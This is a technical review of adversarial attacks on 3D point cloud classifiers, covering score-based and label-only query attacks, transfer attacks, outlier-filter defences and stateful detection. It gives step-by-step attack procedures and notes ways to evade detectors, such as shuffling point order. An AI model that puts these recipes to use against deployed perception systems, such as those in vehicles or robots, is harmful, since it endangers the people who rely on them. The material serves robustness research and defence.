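A pixel stays in its place when an attacker changes its value, but a point moved away from a surface floats in empty space, where a person or a filter can easily notice it. According to the AOF paper, the first adversarial point clouds usually contained many of these outliers.

The standard filter is statistical outlier removal, which *DUP-Net*, a defence paper from 2018, combines with a network that fills in missing detail. He, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization*, describe how the filter works. It measures how far each point is from its nearest neighbours, computes the mean d̄ and standard deviation σ of these distances, and deletes every point whose distance exceeds:

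d̄ + α·σ

The defender chooses α. In an invented example, nine points are each 0.04 from their neighbours, and an attacker has moved a tenth point to a distance of 0.30. The mean distance d̄ is then 0.066 and the standard deviation σ is 0.078. With α = 2, the limit d̄ + ασ is 0.222, so the filter deletes the tenth point.

Huang and colleagues tested this filter against white-box attacks on PointNet. It cut the success rate of an early attack, 3d-Adv, from 99.9% to 12.0%, and that of GeoA³, a later attack that tries to preserve the surface's curvature, from 100% to 69.6%. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' own attack, which slides points along the surface, fell only from 99.8% to 97.4%.

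SimBA's low query counts depended on large moves of this kind. The researchers scaled each object to a unit cube, and SimBA's step was 0.32, about a third of the cube's side. Smaller steps cause less visible damage but take more queries. Max pooling may partly explain the extra queries, because a small change to a non-critical point usually leaves every maximum, and therefore every score, unchanged.

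Outliers can't explain why query attacks came later than white-box attacks, which had the same problem and appeared from 2018 onwards. *DUP-Net* (2018) presents the filter as hard to bypass because it has no useful derivative. That hinders attackers who follow gradients, but an attacker who works from queries doesn't need the derivative.

In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) object to the usual perturbation budgets. L-infinity and L2 attacks tend to move almost every point a little, and people already find unaltered point clouds hard to recognise. Wicker and Kwiatkowska instead count the points the attacker removes. In one example, removing 32 of 2,048 points made PointNet classify a man in a winter coat as a plant.

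### Getting stuck on the boundary

Liu, Tao and colleagues also argue that an attacker who moves a cloud along the decision boundary by changing coordinates can get stuck, because a bulge in the boundary may block the way to a closer point. The cloud then keeps a large, visible distortion. They add that moving points can easily destroy the structure a network uses to recognise the object.

Image attacks can get stuck too, and HopSkipJump's designers suspected that its targeted version did. The attack was still worth publishing in 2019, so this obstacle is a better explanation for why a label-only attack on point clouds might perform badly than for why nobody tried one.

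### The argument from query cost

Some researchers considered query attacks but chose transfer attacks instead. Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, write that query attacks need many queries and are easier to detect. Two months later, in January 2022, the AOF paper called the number of queries "unacceptable from a practical standpoint".

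The evidence for this argument came from images and was weak. The AOF paper cites SignHunter and Square Attack as examples of query attacks, but Square Attack had averaged only 73 queries against ResNet-50. It also credits SimBA with needing fewer queries than any earlier attack. Two months later, Huang and colleagues' figures showed that the cost could be modest on point clouds too. SimBA used 684 queries against PointNet++, which would cost 68 cents at $0.001 per query, a typical price for images.

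Liu and Hu have a somewhat stronger case because they study targeted attacks, which often need thousands of queries on images. Their point about detection is also reasonable, but a detector such as Blacklight would need changes to protect a point cloud service. Blacklight hashes runs of neighbouring values, so an attacker could evade it by shuffling the list of points before each query, which doesn't change the cloud. The service would have to compare clouds regardless of point order, for example using PointNet's 1,024 maxima.

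Transfer attacks on point clouds also often failed. He and colleagues tested several on ModelNet40 with an L-infinity budget of 0.45. AdvPC, the strongest earlier attack in their comparison, fooled the multi-scale version of PointNet++, which Huang and colleagues had also attacked, at most 48.8% of the time when the surrogate was a different network. The new attack by He and colleagues reached 79.7%. On the single-scale version, AdvPC reached up to 64.4% and the new attack up to 85.8%. SimBA's 94.9% came from a separate test without the same budget, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to dismiss query attacks.

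Fees, quotas and detectors can explain why a particular group preferred transfer attacks, but not why query attacks came later to point clouds than to images. Attackers of image classifiers faced the same limits and still developed dozens of query attacks.

### Classifiers inside vehicles and robots

A more plausible explanation is that researchers saw fewer services to attack, though this is only an inference. Several early papers on images tested their attacks on commercial services, but many 3D classifiers run inside vehicles and robots, where an outsider can't send a file and read back the scores.

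Huang and colleagues partly support this inference. They note that their attack needs the model's output and that makers of self-driving cars can protect themselves by keeping that output from leaking. But Liu, Tao and colleagues write of "commercial 3D APIs" that monitor or limit queries, so they assume such services exist, although they don't name one there.

Someone who owns a machine with a built-in classifier might be able to feed the classifier inputs and record the results, without any limit on queries. Huang and colleagues also mention testers whom a company asks to check a model without showing them its details. These testers need query attacks and have permission to use them. Most published experiments attack a network on the researchers' own computer, so a shortage of public services would have reduced the motive for this research without preventing it.

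### When the claim stopped being true

The claim that nobody has adapted query attacks to point clouds is out of date. It stopped being true in March 2022 at the latest, and for label-only attacks in August 2023, when *3DHacker* (2023) introduced one. The table compares these dates with those for images:

| First claimed | Images | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box adversarial examples | 2013 | September 2018 |
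| Score-based query attack | 2017 | March 2022 |
| Label-only query attack | 2017 | August 2023 |

In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, released in September 2018, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) say that they were the first to attack 3D networks with adversarial examples. Score-based query attacks on point clouds followed three and a half years later, and label-only attacks almost five years later. On images, query attacks came about four years after the first white-box attacks, so the 3D field was not unusually slow by this measure. It looks late because the image methods were already available when it began.

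The first query attack on point clouds may predate March 2022. In April 2019, Wicker and Kwiatkowska said their point-removal algorithm works in both white-box and black-box settings, and they defined a black-box attacker as one who can only query the model. If the black-box version counts as a query attack, Huang and colleagues were not the first to propose one for point clouds, although theirs moves points instead of removing them.

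Some later papers repeat the old claim. In 2023, He and colleagues wrote that image attacks "cannot be directly applied to 3D tasks", a year after Huang and colleagues had applied the image attack SimBA directly to point clouds. Liu, Tao and colleagues say in one passage that no one has yet studied attacks along the decision boundary in 3D, although their paper extends *3DHacker*, their own earlier work on such attacks.

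Transfer attacks also remained popular. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows attackers a limited number of queries but assumes that they compute their adversarial clouds on a surrogate model. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) presents another transfer attack, more than three years after the first attack that used queries to move points.

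## Query attacks on point clouds since 2022

Published attacks on point cloud classifiers can often succeed within a few dozen queries if the attacker sees the classifier's scores. If the attacker sees only labels, the best reported averages are between 2,400 and 2,800 queries, although one paper's own settings imply a much higher figure.

### Sliding points along the surface

In *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Huang and colleagues adapt SimBA so that points stay close to the object's surface. They call this the first query-based attack on point cloud recognition. However, they do not cite Wicker and Kwiatkowska's 2019 method, which removes points, so the claim is safer if limited to attacks that move points.

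Plain SimBA shifts one coordinate at a time, which usually lifts a point off the surface. Huang and colleagues instead keep each point on its tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface there. The attack works as follows:

1. For each point, look at its nearest neighbours and find the direction in which they spread least. This is the normal, which sticks straight out of the surface.
2. Run the cloud through a surrogate model and compute the gradient of the margin with respect to each point's position. Discard the part of the gradient that lies along the normal.
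3. Rank the points by the length of what remains, which the paper calls the sensitivity.
4. Take the most sensitive point, slide it by a fixed step ε in the direction of its remaining gradient, and query the victim. Keep the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, try the opposite direction.
5. Stop when the label changes, or go on to the next point.

If g₁ and g₂ are the two components of the gradient within the tangent plane, the sensitivity is:

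s = √(g₁² + g₂²)

If a point lies on a flat tabletop, where the normal is (0, 0, 1), and the surrogate's gradient there is (0.3, 0.4, 1.2), the attacker drops the 1.2, which leaves a sensitivity of 0.5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A second point on the tabletop with the gradient (0.1, 0, 5) has a sensitivity of 0.1. It ranks lower because sliding it along the table would change the margin little, even though lifting it off the table would change the margin a lot.

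The attacker tries both directions because the victim's gradient may have the opposite sign to the surrogate's. The attacker selects each point only once, so an attack on 1,024 points uses at most 2,048 queries after the first.

As in SimBA, the kept steps are at right angles to each other, which limits the total change after T steps of length ε:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √T·ε

With the paper's step size of 0.32, the perturbation's L2 norm is at most 1.6 after 25 kept steps. Each moved point still travels the full 0.32, so the bound does not make individual moves less visible. Sliding a point along a flat surface leaves the shape intact, but near an edge or corner the point can slide off into empty space, a weakness that Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

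### What the ranking saves

The surrogate is useful because different networks tend to be sensitive to the same points. Huang and colleagues compared the most sensitive 30% of points in each ModelNet40 cloud across four networks. On average, two networks shared 75.8% of these points and three shared 40.3%. Random choices would have given 30% and 9%.

The next table gives success rates and mean query counts for untargeted attacks with DGCNN as the surrogate. SimBA+ is a version of SimBA that uses the surrogate's ordinary gradient, without the tangent plane.

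| Victim | SimBA | SimBA+ | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 94.9%; 684 | 95.5%; 603 | 95.8%; 417 |
| SimpleView | 100%; 120 | 100%; 116 | 100%; 102 |
| CurveNet | 100%; 115 | 100%; 99 | 99.9%; 82 |
| PAConv | 100%; 73 | 100%; 67 | 100%; 54 |

The new attack used 39% fewer queries than SimBA on PointNet++ but only 15% fewer on SimpleView. Against PointNet, for which the paper gives no SimBA result, it succeeded on 99.9% of clouds with an average of 30 queries, which would cost three cents at $0.001 per query.

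Replacing the DGCNN surrogate with the weaker PointNet raised the number of queries in the attack on PAConv only from 54 to 55, and the success rate was 99.7%. The choice of ranking had a larger effect. When the researchers ranked points by how much the prediction changed if a point was missing, the attack on PointNet++ took 988 queries on average, more than SimBA takes with no ranking.

Simple defences raised the cost considerably. Huang and colleagues tested random removal of points and the statistical filter that deletes outliers:

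| Defence | PointNet | PAConv | SimpleView |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9%; 30 | 100%; 54 | 100%; 102 |
| Remove 30% of points at random | 96.9%; 151 | 75.4%; 652 | 51.1%; 1,091 |
| Remove 50% of points at random | 93.6%; 260 | 84.4%; 466 | 63.7%; 850 |
| Outlier filter | 89.7%; 639 | 49.2%; 1,188 | 93.3%; 576 |

Randomly removing points works much like noise in an image. When the score changes, the attacker can't tell whether the moved point caused it or the service kept a different set of points. The attack did better on PAConv and SimpleView when the defence removed more points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the networks' lower accuracy on such sparse clouds. Some of these successes may therefore be errors that the networks would have made without the attack.

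### Mixing two clouds by frequency

Averaging two clouds point by point tends to wreck both shapes, so the label-only attack in *3DHacker* mixes the clouds' frequencies instead.

The attacker uses the same graph Fourier transform as AOF, in which slow waves carry the overall shape and fast waves carry the fine detail. If the columns of a matrix V are the waves and x is the list of the points' x-coordinates, the transform and its inverse are:

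x̂ = Vᵀx and x = Vx̂

Each entry of x̂ says how much of one wave the cloud contains. The attacker transforms the original cloud and a cloud from another class, then mixes the entries with separate weights for slow and fast waves:

x̂_slow = 0.85·(original) + 0.15·(other)

x̂_fast = 0.2·(original) + 0.8·(other)

The mixture keeps most of the original's shape and takes most of its fine detail from the other object. In a toy cloud of three points in a row, for example, the points' heights can be split into three waves: a constant (1, 1, 1), a tilt (−1, 0, 1) and a bend (1, −2, 1). The constant and the tilt count as slow, and the bend as fast.

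| Cloud | Constant | Tilt | Bend | Heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5, 1, 2.5 |
| Mixture | 2 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.55, 1.2, 3.25 |

The mixture still rises from left to right like the original, but has most of the other cloud's dent in the middle. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the fast waves are much finer and the dents much smaller.

In the toy example, both clouds share the same waves. Two real objects have different neighbour links and so different waves, and the sign of each wave is arbitrary. The hundredth entry for a chair therefore corresponds only loosely to the hundredth entry for an aeroplane, and the attacker must choose one cloud's waves for the inverse step. This loose match is acceptable because the mixture only has to look like the original and fool the classifier.

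The division into slow and fast waves is also not fully settled. According to *3DHacker*, the slowest 32 waves hold almost 90% of a cloud's energy. According to a later paper from the same group, which cites the same source, it takes the slowest 400 to reach 90%.

### Walking along the boundary

After mixing the original with several other clouds, the 3DHacker attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Query each mixture and discard those that the classifier still labels correctly, along with any that contain a stray point. Keep the one closest to the original.
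2. Run a binary search on the line between this mixture and the original to find the decision boundary.
3. Add random noise to the boundary cloud 50 times, query each copy, and combine the answers into an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct class, as in HopSkipJump.
4. Move the cloud in that direction, then run another binary search back towards the original.
5. If the cloud has not changed, repeat steps 3 and 4 with noise added to the frequencies instead of the coordinates.
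6. Return to step 3, for 200 rounds in total.

The binary search in step 2 averages coordinates point by point, the operation that frequency mixing was meant to replace. Averaging is safe here if the mixture keeps the original's list of points, because each point then has an obvious counterpart.

Step 5 is meant to free a cloud that is stuck behind a bulge in the boundary. Changing one frequency moves many points together, so the attacker can make a large jump without scattering them. On PointNet, walking in both coordinates and frequencies ended with a Hausdorff distance of 0.0136, compared with 0.0198 for coordinates alone and 0.0598 for frequencies alone. The Hausdorff distance in these papers is the largest squared distance from any altered point to its nearest original point, so 0.0136 corresponds to an ordinary distance of about 0.12 in a ball of radius 1.

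The tests also suggest that 50 noisy copies per round are more than necessary. Using 10 copies cut the number of probes by four fifths and increased the final distance by about a fifth, to 0.0164.

Starting from a plain average of coordinates gave a distance of 0.0275, twice that of the frequency mixture. Starting from random noise gave 0.0256. So the obstacle to point-by-point averaging made the attack worse but did not make it fail.

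### Learned weights and a semicircular search

In *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (first posted in 2024 and later revised), Liu, Tao and colleagues change 3DHacker's mixing weights and how the attacker searches for the boundary.

Fixed weights suit some pairs of objects better than others. The attacker therefore trains a small network to distinguish mixed clouds from genuine ones, adjusts the weights until the network classifies the mixtures as genuine, and stores the successful weights for each class. These steps require a collection of clouds but no queries to the victim.

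The new search follows a semicircle, an idea from the SurFree image attack. The diameter runs from the original cloud to the current boundary cloud, and the semicircle bends in the direction of the estimated normal to the boundary. If the diameter has length r, a point on the semicircle at an angle φ from it, measured at the original, lies at this distance from the original:

r·cos φ

Every point on the curve is therefore closer to the original than the current boundary cloud is. The attacker runs a binary search over the angle to find the last point that the classifier gets wrong.

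In the earlier HopSkipJump example, the attacker started at (4, 3) on the boundary y = 3, and two rounds reduced the distance to the original at (0, 0) from 5 to 3.11. The semicircle from (4, 3) crosses the boundary again at (0, 3), the closest boundary point to the original, so a single search reduces the distance to 3.

That works for any flat boundary if the attacker knows the normal exactly. In a cloud with 3,072 coordinates, a normal estimated from 30 labels has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 to the true normal, so one search gains much less.

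Liu, Tao and colleagues measured the parts separately by adding them one after another. These are the results on PointNet:

| Version | Success rate | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mix and walk in coordinates only | 82.8% | 0.0634 |
| Mix by frequency | 83.5% | 0.0274 |
| Also walk in frequencies | 92.7% | 0.0144 |
| Also learn the weights | 100% | 0.0141 |
| Also search along a semicircle | 100% | 0.0123 |

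Most of the reduction in distance came from the two frequency steps, which 3DHacker already had. Learning the weights mainly raised the success rate. On PAConv, frequency mixing cut the distance to a quarter but lowered the success rate from 79.4% to 72.9% until the researchers added the other parts.

### Smaller changes for many more queries

The main test used 250 ModelNet40 objects, 25 from each of ten classes, and six classifiers. The new attack fooled all six classifiers every time. The table gives the Hausdorff distances for the three classifiers that the 2023 paper had also used:

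| Victim | Huang and colleagues (scores) | 3DHacker (labels) | Liu, Tao and colleagues (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0431 | 0.0136 | 0.0123 |
| PointNet++ | 0.0444 | 0.0245 | 0.0209 |
| DGCNN | 0.0336 | 0.0129 | 0.0125 |

The new attack's distances were 0.0037 on PAConv, 0.0112 on SimpleView and 0.0103 on CurveNet. Its advantage over 3DHacker ranged from 3% on DGCNN to 32% on CurveNet.

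Attacks that see only labels beat one that sees the scores, in large part because they stop later. Huang and colleagues' attacker, which sees the scores, takes large steps and stops at the first wrong label, after about 30 queries on PointNet. The label-only attacker starts from a point cloud that is already misclassified and spends thousands of queries making the change smaller.

The comparison also depends on how distance is measured. The score-based attack does better on PointNet under the Chamfer distance, which averages over all points instead of taking the worst one, with 0.0003 compared with 0.0011. It moves fewer than 30 of the 1,024 points, while the label-only attacks move all of them slightly.

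The table may also compare a targeted attack with untargeted ones. Liu, Tao and colleagues describe their attack as targeted, but their figures for the score-based attack on PointNet and PointNet++ are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for untargeted attacks. Their figures for 3DHacker are also identical to the 2023 ones, and *3DHacker* counts any wrong label as a success. If the older results are untargeted, the new attack had the harder task, and the table understates its advantage.

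The new attack succeeded more often than both older ones against defended networks. With the outlier filter, its success rates were 93.8% on PointNet, 86.0% on PointNet++ and 88.3% on DGCNN, while 3DHacker's were 90.4%, 82.7% and 85.4%. The new attack's lowest rate on these three networks was 76.5%, on PointNet++ with 30% of the points removed at random.

### A query count that does not add up

Liu, Tao and colleagues report these average query counts:

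| Victim | Finding the boundary | Walking along it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 124 | 2,281 | 2,405 |
| PointNet++ | 156 | 2,644 | 2,800 |
| DGCNN | 142 | 2,518 | 2,660 |

These totals conflict with the settings in the same paper. The attacker is supposed to use 30√t probes to estimate the normal in round t, for 100 rounds. The probes alone then come to:

30·(√1 + √2 + … + √100) ≈ 20,144

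This is almost nine times the 2,281 queries reported for walking on PointNet, even without counting the searches along the semicircle. Over 100 rounds, 2,281 queries average about 23 per round, fewer than the 30 probes that the first round should take. At the stated rate, the 2,281 queries would run out after 23 rounds.

The paper's figure for the older search method, 13,392 queries for 200 rounds of binary search, does not have this problem. At 3DHacker's 50 probes per round, the estimates take 10,000 queries, which leaves a plausible 17 or so per round for the searches.

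The researchers may have used far fewer queries than they state, or left some out of the count. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is best to assume that the new attack on PointNet needs between 2,400 and more than 20,000 queries per object. At $0.001 per query, that is about $2.40 to just over $20 per object.

Liu, Tao and colleagues also show how the result on PointNet depends on the query budget:

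| Query budget | Success rate | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.4% | 0.0354 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.0216 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.0148 |
| 2,405 | 100% | 0.0123 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.0105 |

An attack that starts from a misclassified cloud has already fooled the classifier. Finding the boundary takes 124 queries on average, so a success rate of only 82.4% after 500 queries suggests either that some objects take much longer or that the researchers also required the change to be small.

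An attacker who can see scores and can make only a few queries has little reason to use this method. At 500 queries, its distance is only slightly below the 0.0431 that Huang and colleagues reach in about 30, and it fails more often. It is more useful to an attacker who sees only labels or wants the change to be hard to notice.

### Eidos

In *Eidos*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) present a mainly white-box attack. It follows the gradient until the classifier errs, then reduces several measures of visible change while trying to keep the wrong label. They also adapt it to query access, with DGCNN as the surrogate and PAConv as the victim.

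In this setting, Eidos and Huang and colleagues' attack both succeeded every time. Eidos reduced the L2 norm from 3.73 to 3.52 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.0876 to 0.0856, but took 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues give no query counts, so it is unclear whether the small improvement requires extra queries.

### One object that misleads a model in many rooms

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Liu and Hu, 2025) attacks models that work on whole indoor scenes. These models take a scanned room and a sentence such as "the red chair in the middle of the room", and return a box around the matching object rather than a class label.

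The attacker places an ordinary object, such as a bag or a bin, on a flat surface near the described object. They then move the added object's points until the model puts its box around that object instead. The same altered object should work in any room without further changes.

To guide the changes, the attacker adds slight noise to the object, queries the model and measures how much the returned box overlaps the added object's box. An overlap above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, counts as a success and anything else as a failure. Liu and Hu call this a hard-label attack, but the model returns more information than a class label, and the attacker chooses to reduce it to a yes-or-no answer.

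They tested seven models on three collections of rooms and descriptions. On one collection, Nr3D, the models found the right object for 34.2% to 64.4% of descriptions without the attack and 11.1% to 21.3% with it. The accuracy of EDA, one of the strongest models, fell from 53.7% to 16.4%. These figures compare rooms that contain the altered object with rooms that contain no extra object, so they do not show how much an unaltered bag beside the target would lower accuracy.

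Fine-tuning was the most effective defence. It raised EDA's accuracy under attack from 16.0% to 34.6% on another dataset, ScanRefer, while randomly sampling the points made almost no difference.

The attack uses 100 queries for each estimate, runs for 50 rounds and trains on about 200 rooms. This takes 1 million queries in total if the attacker puts every noisy version of the object in every room, or 5,000 if the attacker spreads the 100 queries over the rooms. After training, the attacker can use the object in new rooms without further queries.

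### Attacks that avoid queries

Other researchers still try to attack without querying the victim. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* concentrates on the features that matter most for classification. It relies on different networks using similar features, much as Huang and colleagues rely on different networks being sensitive to the same points. But Huang and colleagues' attacker checks each guess against the victim, while a transfer attacker finds out only at the end whether the guesses were right.

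*NoPain*, also from 2025, presents a self-described "no-box" attack that looks for boundaries in the data distribution instead of in a particular classifier.

Liu, Tao and colleagues compare their attack with NoPain, which they list among the white-box methods with a success rate of 100%, like every other attack in the table. Their figures for NoPain on PointNet, including a Hausdorff distance of 0.0152, are therefore little evidence of how often it would fool a classifier that the attacker can't see. A fair comparison would give each attack the same limit on distortion and count the failures, as He and colleagues did for transfer attacks.

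### No tests on services or against stateful detection

The researchers ran these query attacks on networks they trained themselves or downloaded. They reported no tests on a commercial service or against a stateful detector.

Liu, Tao and colleagues name two commercial services as settings where a low query count matters, a "Google Cloud 3D Data API" and Sketchfab. They cite a reference titled "Google street view api" for the first and a paper about a collection of 3D models for the second. Neither title suggests a service that classifies point clouds. The researchers also mention self-driving cars, where they say security checks must finish within milliseconds, but their attack takes 2.42 seconds per object.

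Judging roughly by query counts, Huang and colleagues' attack on PointNet would usually finish before a detector like the one from 2019 could flag it, because that detector needs 50 stored queries first. An attack with 2,405 queries could lose about 47 accounts to such a detector, and one with 20,000 could lose almost 400.

A detector designed for point clouds might do much better against the score-based attack. Between consecutive queries, the attacker changes at most two of the 1,024 points, by undoing a rejected move and trying another. A service that compared the two clouds regardless of point order would find at least 1,022 exact matches. The attacker could prevent these matches by adding a little noise to every point, but the noise would also make it harder to tell whether moving a single point had lowered the score.
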